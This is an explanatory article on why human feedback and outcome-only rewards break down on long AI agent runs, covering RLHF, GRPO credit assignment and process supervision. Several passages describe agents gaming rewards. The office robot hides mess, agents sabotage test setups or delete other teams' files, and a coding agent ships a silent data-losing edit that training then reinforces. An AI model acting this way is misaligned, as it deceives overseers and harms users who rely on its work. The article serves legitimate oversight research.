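# Why human feedback becomes impractical on long AI agent runs

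## What an agent run is and how feedback trains a model

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next, until it writes a final message and stops. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For chatbots, much of the scoring is based on the judgments of people who read answers and said which they preferred. An agent that spends hours changing a company's code can leave a record of hundreds of actions. People scoring it may not have time to read it all, or may read it and still miss what went wrong.

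### The agent loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how it works. A program on the user's machine sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

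One pass of the loop is a step, which usually consists of some reasoning, one action and its result. The pattern owes much to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model write free-form text between its other actions. These "thoughts" change nothing in the outside world, but they become part of the text the model processes before its next action, so they can hold a plan, a reminder or a conclusion from the last result.

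A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the first step to the last. For a coding agent, it includes the commands, the edits to files, the output of the tools (file contents, error messages, test results) and the agent's notes to itself. Codex has a tool just for writing and updating a plan. Parts of the record can be hard to access. In Bolin's examples, the developer receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block. When the conversation grows too long for the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so late in a long run the model no longer works from the full trajectory.

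In an agent run, the model chooses the steps, not the person who set the task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process and picks its own tools, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance. The programmer can attach a check to the third stage of a workflow because that stage is always the same kind of thing. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where it is hard or impossible to predict how many steps the work will take, so nobody can write a marking scheme for those steps in advance. Two attempts at the same task may have almost no steps in common.

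Early agent runs were short enough that this did not matter much. Yao and colleagues had a model answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, and allowed it seven steps on one set of questions and five on another before switching to a different method. More steps did not improve the results. To find out why runs succeeded or failed, they labelled 100 of them by hand. That is feasible when a run has seven steps and a search returns five sentences. A run of 200 steps is nearly thirty times as long, and any step may print a whole file.

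### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for most useful work nobody can write a formula for that score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases it on people's judgements instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. So people judged a small sample, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict how they would judge the rest.

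The agent first makes some attempts at the task. Software picks pairs of clips from these attempts, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The reward model then learns to predict these choices. It assigns a number to every action in its situation, adds up the numbers over a clip to get a total R, and turns two totals into a probability:

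P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If clip A's total is 1 higher than clip B's, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen; a lead of 2 gives 88%. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. A forecast of 73% for A gives a penalty of 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Over hundreds or thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the predicted rewards to best match people's choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with a high predicted reward become more likely. The changed agent produces new clips for people to compare, and the process repeats.

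Giving this feedback took little human time. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison, the experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Language-model developers adopted the procedure but applied it to a larger unit, the complete response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The reward model took in the prompt and one complete response and returned a single number, and the episode ended there.

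All of this assumes that the judge can take in everything they are judging. That is true for two seconds of a video game and mostly true for a few paragraphs of text, but not for a long agent run. Someone comparing two 200-step attempts would have to read 400 steps and still remember the early ones when they reached the late ones. Cutting the runs into clips probably does not solve this. A two-second clip can show that a car is drifting off the road, but whether an edit to a database query is correct can depend on what the tables contain, and the agent may have looked at them ninety steps earlier.

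Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Random errors favour neither side, so they average out with enough comparisons. Errors caused by a fault that reviewers cannot see do not, because reviewers will prefer the faulty attempt whenever it looks better. The reward model will learn that preference quite accurately, and training will then produce more of the fault.

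### One score for the run, or one for each step

An outcome reward is one score for a whole trajectory, based only on the final result. A person, a reward model, or a program that runs tests can supply it. It is attractive when a program can check the answer. In 2022, Yao and colleagues wanted example runs for training smaller models but found it too hard to annotate reasoning and actions by hand at scale, so they kept 3,000 runs that had ended in the right answer. Runs selected this way can still contain errors. When they labelled a sample of successful agent runs by hand, they found that the model had made up reasoning or facts in 6% of them. An outcome reward also doesn't identify which steps caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

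Step feedback, which the research literature mostly calls process supervision, is a separate judgement of each step. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes a similar method from around 2009. Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was training a network to play a kart-racing game. He let the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed if he were driving, and retrained it on his corrections before each lap. After a few laps it could stay on the track. This was strictly imitation learning, since the network copied Ross's choices and received no score. Ross could manage the job because he had only two mistakes to correct, driving too far left and driving too far right. A language model can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list, and the article concludes that there are not enough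 people to respond to every mistake.

The number of judgements also grows with the length of the run. Judging every step in a thousand attempts of 200 steps each would take 200,000 judgements. This explains the interest in process reward models, which learn to predict how good each step is. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and finds the same trend across the field. A single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, so researchers create signals for individual steps.

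### Where the worry comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the difficulty well before agents of this kind existed. It listed the difficulty among five research problems, under the names "scalable supervision" and "scalable oversight", which refer to cases where the designer has a way to evaluate the agent but it is impractical to use often. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would be scored on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess. For a coding agent, the test suite serves as the quicker check.

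Amodei and colleagues also noted that an agent may act too often or too fast for a person to check each risky action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about speed for current systems and adds that supervision scales badly when the agent works outside the reviewer's expertise.

Two years later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward models as a general way of training agents to do what their users intend. They accepted that feedback on every interaction is "usually not practical". With a reward model, the user only has to judge outcomes. They explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They also identified cases where people cannot evaluate outcomes unaided, such as machine code, a corporate network, or anything whose effects show up late.

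They give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel, and observe that the user would have to read the entire novel to give a score. Reading a novel is far easier than writing one, so the assumption holds, but reading one for every score still takes too long when someone needs thousands of scores.

### A faster pipeline

Suppose a company asks an agent to make a data pipeline faster. The pipeline is a nightly program that takes the day's orders, looks up each order's customer in a second table, and writes the combined rows to a table the finance team uses. The agent takes 200 steps. It reads the code, times the slow parts, tries some changes, undoes a few of them and runs the tests.

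At step 137, the agent rewrites the join, the operation that matches orders to customers. The old join kept every order and left blanks where no customer matched, but the new one keeps only orders with a match. People who checked out as guests have no entry in the customer table, so their orders are missing from the output. The pipeline runs faster, as the company asked, without crashing or showing an error message. All the tests pass because their small data sample contains no guest orders. A fault that produces no error message and passes the available tests is called a silent defect.

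An outcome reward that combines test results with running time would give this run the maximum score. In its closing message, the agent can correctly tell the user that the pipeline is faster and that all tests pass. Training on the run with that score makes everything the agent did more likely in future runs, including the edit at step 137.

A reviewer who read only the closing message would miss the fault. Reading the final code changes might be enough, since they include the rewritten join, but it looks like normal code. The reviewer would have to see that the type of join had changed, know that some orders have no customer, and know that the finance team wants those orders counted. Only the change of join is visible in the code. Anthropic says of coding agents in general that automated tests help verify that the code works, but human review remains crucial for checking that it fits the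 requirements of the wider system.

The agent's own reasoning may not help either. Suppose the agent writes at step 137 that every order has a customer, so the two joins are equivalent. To check this, a reviewer has to go back to step 46, where the agent looked at the tables, and notice that it was looking at the sample data.

A data engineer might skip the reading and compare the number of rows in the output before and after the change. That would quickly reveal the missing orders, but not which of the 200 steps lost them, which a reviewer needs to know to give step feedback. It would also miss a rounding error or a shifted time zone, since either can leave the number of rows unchanged.

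## What a single score for the final result leaves out

With enough attempts, a model can learn from an outcome reward which steps help, even though nobody judges the steps, but it can also learn to repeat mistakes such as the faulty join at step 137.

### From one score to a changed model

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods. The policy is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses among possible actions in each situation. A policy-gradient method lets the model act, then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions that went better than expected become more likely and actions that went worse become less likely. In the notation of *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), simplified to a single attempt of T steps, the adjustment is

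change in parameters ∝ sum over steps t = 1 to T of A(t) × ∇ log π(action t | situation t)

Here π is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage, A(t), scales that move and reverses it when A(t) is negative.

The formula allows a different advantage at every step, but an outcome reward supplies only one number per attempt. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems, handles this by giving the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

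An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network called a critic to predict the final reward from any point in the run. This lets PPO give different steps different advantages, but the critic takes extra memory and its predictions can be wrong. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, did well without one.

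Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at speeding up the pipeline. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and the pipeline finishes within a set time, and 0 otherwise. Two attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.25. The successes lie 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it. Squaring these distances, averaging them over the eight attempts and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Then

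advantage of every step in a success = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

advantage of every step in a failure = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The run with the faulty join is one of the two successes, so step 137 gets +1.73 and training makes that edit more likely. Step 46, where the agent looked at the sample tables, also gets +1.73, as does every change the agent tried and then undid. If one of the six failed attempts kept the old join, which includes guest orders, but missed the time limit, its decision to keep the join gets −0.58.

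The division makes rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its steps would have received +2.65. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is a problem for hard tasks, because when each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups of eight contain no successes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than other methods need, because the advantage comes entirely from comparison within the group. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per task.

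### What it means for a step to deserve credit

GRPO barely addresses the credit assignment problem within an attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. According to the survey, typical agent runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for fixing software bugs, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

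Zhang defines a step's credit as the difference in average final reward between two large sets of runs. Every run starts from the exact situation before the step and is finished under the same conditions. In one set, the agent takes the action it originally took, and in the other, it takes a different action. A step has no single credit, because the difference depends on which action is substituted, who finishes the runs and how they are scored.

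Reading the record can't always replace this experiment, as Zhang proves with a small example. In essence, an agent uses command A on one type of machine and command B on another, the record doesn't show the type, and every run succeeds. Perhaps A works on both types and B works only on its own, which would make A the better command, or perhaps the reverse is true. The records would be identical either way, so no method that uses only the records could determine whether choosing A over B deserves positive or negative credit.

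GRPO relies on averages over many attempts instead of running the experiment. A step that makes no difference, such as listing the files in a folder twice, is as likely to appear in a failed attempt as in a successful one. A quarter of its advantages are therefore +1.73 and three quarters are −0.58, and they cancel out. A step that helps is more likely to appear in a successful attempt, so its average advantage is positive. The advantages in a single attempt are crude, but with enough attempts, a step's average advantage reflects whether it helps.

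### Why long runs need more attempts

A toy model shows roughly how many attempts it takes to learn from final scores alone which of two options is better. Suppose an attempt has T steps, each step adds some points to the final score, and the points from each step vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. At one step the agent can choose between two options, and the better option is worth 1 extra point on average.

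The random variation from all T steps adds up, so the final score has a variance of T. With n attempts for each option, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2T/n). For the 1-point difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, n must be 8T. That is 56 attempts per option for a run of seven steps and 1,600 for a run of 200. Each attempt is also longer, so the total number of steps per option rises from 392 to 320,000.

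If someone could see the points from the one step that matters, including their random variation, 8 attempts per option would be enough for a run of any length. This is the efficiency argument for step feedback. But in the toy model, judging all 200 steps of 8 attempts takes 1,600 judgements, as many as the outcome scores they replace. The saving is in agent runs, since each option needs 8 instead of 1,600. That saving may not be worthwhile when a program can score outcomes with almost no effort but people would have to score the steps.

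The toy model assumes that points add up, that steps don't affect each other and all vary by about the same amount, and that the better option's advantage doesn't depend on the length of the run. It also assumes that the same choice comes up in every attempt. This last assumption makes outcome rewards look better than they would on real agent tasks, where two attempts may have few steps in common.

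Unlike the reward in the toy model, a pass/fail reward is always 0 or 1, so its variation can't keep growing with the number of steps. The noise comes from the update, which adds up a ∇ log π term from every step and multiplies them all by the same final result. These terms point in partly random directions, and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growth in the variance of their sum to a random walk. Wei and colleagues prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the size of each step's term is limited, the variance of the basic policy-gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Their result for noise relative to signal also assumes that the average update does not shrink as runs get longer. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reaches approximately linear growth under its own assumptions.

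Wei and colleagues also measured the noise scale in two simulated control tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a running robot, HalfCheetah. The noise scale is roughly the number of attempts per update at which noise and signal are equally strong. They raised the number of actions per attempt from 5 to 200, a factor of 40, and gave the reward only at the end of each attempt. GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum, a factor of 41, and from 144 to 4,032 for HalfCheetah, a factor of 28. Both increases are close to the linear prediction, though the tests used small networks controlling simple bodies, not language models.

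On some tasks, the number of samples needed to judge a decision probably grows faster than linearly with the length of the run. If any later mistake ruins the whole run, a good early decision rarely improves the result. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, finds that the number of samples needed to judge such a decision is proportional to 1/P, where P is the chance that the rest of the run succeeds. Step 137 of 200 has 63 steps after it. If each of those has a 99% chance of going right, P is 53%, and judging step 137 takes about twice as many samples as it would if the later steps were certain to succeed. At 95% per step, P is 4% and it takes about 25 times as many. Judging the first step, which has 199 steps after it, takes about 27,000 times as many at the same 95% rate. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) likewise argues that the variation in final results after a given action can grow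 exponentially with the length of the run. The problem is less severe when the agent can recover from mistakes, as agents that can run tests and undo edits often can.

### A theorem in favour of outcome scores

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They dispute the usual conclusion that outcome rewards are much less informative than step feedback.

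The argument starts with a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each with only a total score, and assumes that each total is the sum of hidden step scores. A program searches a set of candidate scoring rules for the one whose step scores add up closest to the recorded totals across the attempts. It then uses that rule to fill in the missing step scores, which any learning method that needs step scores can use.

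Jia and colleagues show that errors that cancel in the recorded totals can do only limited damage. A rule might overrate one step and underrate another, yet get every recorded total right. Those errors would no longer cancel if a new model combined the steps differently. But many recorded attempts pass through the same situation, arriving and leaving by different routes. A rule that misjudged the routes in and compensated on the routes out would get the totals wrong for some combinations of routes. So a rule that fits the totals well must also be nearly right about the parts of an attempt before and after each common situation.

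Their bound on the error, when the filled-in scores are used to estimate how well a new policy would do, is

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts, M the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage by comparing the new policy with the old one, which produced the recordings. Each combination of situation and action at each step has a ratio, which is how often the new policy reaches it divided by how often the old policy did. C is the largest of these ratios. If C is 10, no combination at any step is more than ten times as common under the new policy as under the old one. If the new policy reaches a combination at some step that the old one never reached at that step, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

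The result requires coverage only of single steps. Earlier analyses often needed coverage of whole trajectories, which is far harder to get. If the new policy favours its preferred action by a factor of 1.1 at each of 200 steps, and no step changes which situations come later, the ratio is 1.1 for any single step but 1.1 to the power of 200, or about 190 million, for the whole preferred trajectory.

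A polynomial requirement can still be very large. To keep the bound constant as runs get longer, the number of attempts has to grow with the cube of H, the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 200 multiplies it by 8,000, and going from 1 step to 200 multiplies it by 8 million. This is an upper limit, and the true requirement may be much lower. Jia and colleagues leave removing such factors to future work. The theorem is compatible with the toy model because a requirement that grows in proportion to T is also polynomial. But a factor of 200 matters a great deal to someone paying for agent runs that take hours, even though the requirement is polynomial with or without it.

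The coverage assumption also fits language-model agents poorly. The proof needs situations that many attempts share, but a language model's situation is normally the whole text so far, and two long attempts almost never produce the same text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token simply extends the text, coverage of single steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, because the last situation contains everything before it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, similarly say that training methods that group identical situations fail in open-ended language environments because overlap is rare. The assumption might hold in some cases if situations were described more briefly. For example, two coding runs that have arrived at identical files could count as being in the same situation, if nothing else about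 their history mattered.

The theorem also concerns recorded data, whereas in agent training the model usually makes new attempts as it learns. A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), covers that case. It gives an algorithm that learns from outcome rewards and, given good coverage, needs a number of attempts that again grows with the cube of the number of steps. But it also shows that outcome rewards can be a poor source of information even on short runs. It constructs a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown quantities. With step rewards, known methods need a number of attempts that grows roughly with d², while with outcome rewards any method needs a number that grows exponentially in d.

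*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) summarises a related result for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples instead of rewards. According to the paper, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the chain of thought's length when the learner sees the intermediate steps, and in general linearly with that length when it sees only final answers.

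Jia and colleagues conclude that if feedback on each step works better in practice than outcome rewards, the likely cause is the learning algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This seems a fair challenge to the view that outcome rewards can't work in principle. GRPO, for example, makes little use of the information it has because it gives every step the same advantage.

### How far outcome rewards have carried agents

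Practice in 2025 and 2026 gives the optimists considerable support. Zhang describes how DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long chains of mathematical reasoning from rewards for correct final answers, without a reward model for steps or anything else. Developers of software agents adopted the same approach. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which proposes a way to score individual steps, reports that recent systems for training these agents still use sparse rewards attached to the whole trajectory.

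*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of such training, describes a typical setup with about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub. The agent issued commands until it submitted its changes, and the reward was 1 if the repository's test suite passed and 0 otherwise.

Experiments by Wei and colleagues show how much the lack of step information can hurt training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns per attempt and an average of 26 to 30. The reward came from hidden tests on the machine's final state. Some runs used GRPO, and the others used PPO with a critic, which learned from the same final rewards but could see the hidden tests during training. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, the runs with a critic scored up to 5.9 points higher on two test benchmarks. With 2,048 attempts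 per update, all the methods finished within 0.6 points of each other.

GRPO made up the deficit by using more attempts, which took much more computing at the smaller sizes. One critic version with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing, an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO used 18–29% less computing than the critic versions. Wei and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. The results are also for 30 turns, far fewer than several hundred.

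There is also evidence that finer scores help. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO with a separate score for each reasoning step did better on two mathematics benchmarks than GRPO with one score per answer. Several newer methods compute step scores for agents automatically, with reported gains. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows for step scores that speed up learning by a polynomial factor.

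In their survey of long agent tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the length of task that leading models can complete has grown roughly exponentially across model generations. This suggests that training on long tasks has not stalled, but it doesn't show how much outcome rewards contributed, because much else changed between those generations. They also warn that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes reflect weak tests or leaked training data rather than real fixes.

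### Bad conduct behind a good result

One reason for wanting step feedback is to help a model learn to get a high score in fewer attempts. The theorem and experiments above are all about this kind of efficiency. Another reason is to train an agent not to cheat, do something harmful, or cause side effects that the score doesn't measure, since it can do any of these and still get a high score.

The faulty join shows why learning more efficiently doesn't guarantee good conduct. In the toy model, random variation hides the value of a step, and more attempts reveal it. But the faulty join is a good step as measured by the reward, because it makes the pipeline faster and causes no test to fail. Zhang's experiment would restore the situation and put the old join back. If the old join was too slow, the experiment would give the faulty join positive credit. A million attempts would only make that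 credit more precise, and a more efficient learning method would learn the habit sooner.

Jia and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, because it recovers step scores that add up to the recorded totals. If losing the guest orders takes nothing off the total, the correct recovered score for step 137 includes no penalty for losing them. The theorem takes the outcome reward as given, so it can't show that the reward measures what the finance team wants.

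*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a piece of reasoning leads to a correct outcome, and that receives a reward only for the prediction. Under certain conditions, the thoughts have to contain information about which steps were right, even though nobody labelled the steps. Two of these conditions are that the model can't guess the outcome by a shortcut and that the outcome depends closely on whether the steps were correct. The outcome often does depend on the steps in a mathematics problem. In the pipeline run, the outcome was a pass despite a wrong step, so there is little reason to expect outcome training to teach a model to notice the error.

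Better tests would solve part of this problem. Adding a guest order to the sample data would expose the faulty join, because the missing orders are part of the final result. But better tests help only with faults that someone has thought of, and some bad conduct leaves no trace in the result. An agent could free up disk space by deleting another team's files, or test its changes by copying customer records to a server outside the company, and still produce a perfect pipeline.

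Developers have already had to guard against the more obvious kinds of cheating. *What Broke & Why* recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, partly so that it cannot "win" by sabotaging the test setup. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a stricter scoring procedure. A program starts a new container, an isolated copy of the computing environment, and resets the code to its original version. It then applies the agent's edits, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The agent gets a reward only if the tests that its edits were supposed to make pass now do, and the tests that passed before still pass.

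This stops an agent from earning a reward by rewriting the protected tests. It also makes the score depend only on the agent's edits. If the agent deleted files in its original container, those deletions don't carry over to scoring. An agent that worked out the fix would get the same reward as one that found it somewhere it had no permission to look, as long as they made the same edits.

Developers could add penalties for particular actions, such as deleting files outside the project folder. The reward would then also depend on the steps, which a program would check against a list. Such a list can cover actions that a rule can describe, but it is less useful for an edit like the one at step 137, which looks like ordinary work.

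Scoring every step doesn't necessarily measure conduct either. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) credits each of a search agent's tool calls by how much its result raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. This addresses a real weakness of outcome rewards, since GRPO penalises every step of a failed search, even the useful ones. But a search that turned up a leaked copy of the answer would presumably earn a great deal of credit, because the step scores, though finer than an outcome reward, still measure progress towards the same result.

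To train for conduct, whoever judges the steps needs a standard that doesn't come from the final score.

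## Human feedback on each step, from mathematics to agents

Such a standard could come from a person who reads each step and judges it on its merits. Researchers first tested this on mathematics, where it worked well. Agent runs lack most of the conditions that helped it work there.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). The model wrote its solutions one step per line. The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

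A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model calculated six masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, which is correct.

For outcome feedback, the researchers had the model write many solutions, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated. For step feedback, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written out in full. Each model then answered by majority vote over 96 attempts. Final-answer error rates were almost the same, at 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with imitation, but trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4% respectively. Outcome feedback took much less effort to supply, since a final answer takes one to four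 tokens and a worked solution takes hundreds.

Uesato and colleagues also had people judge the model's own steps. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. That left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, or about six steps per solution.

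They used these labels to train a process reward model, which then helped choose among the imitation-trained model's 96 attempts. Trace error fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. But a reward model trained only on final answers reduced it to 4.4%, and the measurements were too noisy to separate the two. This outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to spoil the result.

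Step feedback produced sounder reasoning, but in this setting a reward model trained on final answers alone could produce most of that improvement. People disagreed about which steps were wrong, even in these short solutions to school problems. The trace error of 19.8% is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

### Eight hundred thousand labels

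Six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models built on GPT-4 and competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Positive steps were correct and reasonable, while neutral steps were ambiguous, for example technically valid but a poor suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

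To avoid spending this effort on obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best process reward model so far. Each had to contain a step that the reward model had misjudged. In a later simulation, they estimated that labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly selected ones.

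A process reward model is a language model that takes in the problem and the solution so far, and outputs a probability at the end of each step that the step is correct. Training adjusts it to match the labellers' verdicts, using the same logarithmic penalty as a reward model that learns from comparisons. Labellers stopped at the first incorrect step. This reduced their work, and one incorrect step is enough to show that a solution fails.

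To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the steps:

score of a solution = p(step 1 correct) × p(step 2 correct) × … × p(last step correct)

Suppose one solution has ten steps scored at 98% each, and another has nine steps at 99% and one at 40%. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.82 for the first solution and 0.37 for the second. Averaging them would give 0.98 and 0.93, which nearly hides the doubtful step. Multiplication suits mathematics because one wrong line can make everything after it worthless.

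In the main test, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model's picks had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent exams and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

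The main comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many, but the process reward model's were harder. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model learned from the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model to label the solutions. The reward models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data they tried.

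OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the result as a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance developers give up by choosing a safer method, but here the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better. OpenAI added that it was unknown how far this would extend beyond mathematics.

The experiment also tested less than the term suggests, because Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. A reward model that chooses well among finished solutions may do worse in training, which pushes the model being trained to write whatever gets a high score. Uesato and colleagues did train on such scores. Starting from the imitation-trained model, they got a trace error of 3.8% with a process reward model and 3.4% with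 an outcome reward model, again no clear difference.

### What mathematics made easy

A typical solution in these experiments had six to eleven steps, and a labeller could check most of them by reading the problem and the earlier steps. The correct answer was known in advance. For GSM8K, labellers also had a complete solution beside the one they were checking.

Lightman and colleagues could also use the known answer to decide where to look for mistakes. A solution with the wrong answer must contain a mistake, so a labeller who found none knew to look again. Sending only failed runs to reviewers would leave out the pipeline run with the faulty join, and a reviewer who did get that run would have no hint that anything was wrong.

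The labels in PRM800K would cover only 4,000 agent runs of 200 steps each, even if judging an agent's step took no more work than judging a line of algebra. It usually takes more, because whether a step is right can depend on things outside the text, just as the edit at step 137 depends on what the real tables contain.

Search agents have a milder version of this problem. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for systems that look up documents. It notes that research on these reward models has focused on formal reasoning, where logic can show whether a step is correct. When a step uses retrieved text, a judge has to check both the reasoning and whether the text supports it.

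An agent's actions can also have effects much later. Looking at the sample tables at step 46 was sensible, and did harm only because 91 steps later the agent treated the sample as the real data. A reviewer judging step 46 when it happened would approve it, while one who knew the whole run might call it the origin of the fault. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the correctness of a single agent action as "not clear-cut" and something that has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. That works well enough for teaching an agent to succeed, but judging its conduct that way means relying again on the final score that step feedback was supposed to replace.

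Agents also learn about a system by trying things. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to count a step as a major mistake if the correct solution was no longer reachable "without undoing that step". That rule works for arithmetic, but an agent may have to undo a step that was the right experiment to run. For example, it might try a query it expects to be faster, measure it, find it slower and restore the old one.

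Some rubrics allow for this. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, a step that leads in the wrong direction is acceptable if the approach was logical. But the judge must also mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. For an agent, this rule would make the edit at step 137 count as bad, along with many good edits to unfamiliar code.

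The ranking formula also fits agents poorly. If each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the run scores 0.13. That may be an accurate estimate of the chance that the run has no mistakes, but an agent that makes a mistake at step 20 and fixes it at step 25 can still deliver a good pipeline. Stopping the labels at the first mistake would be even worse, because step 137 would then get no label.

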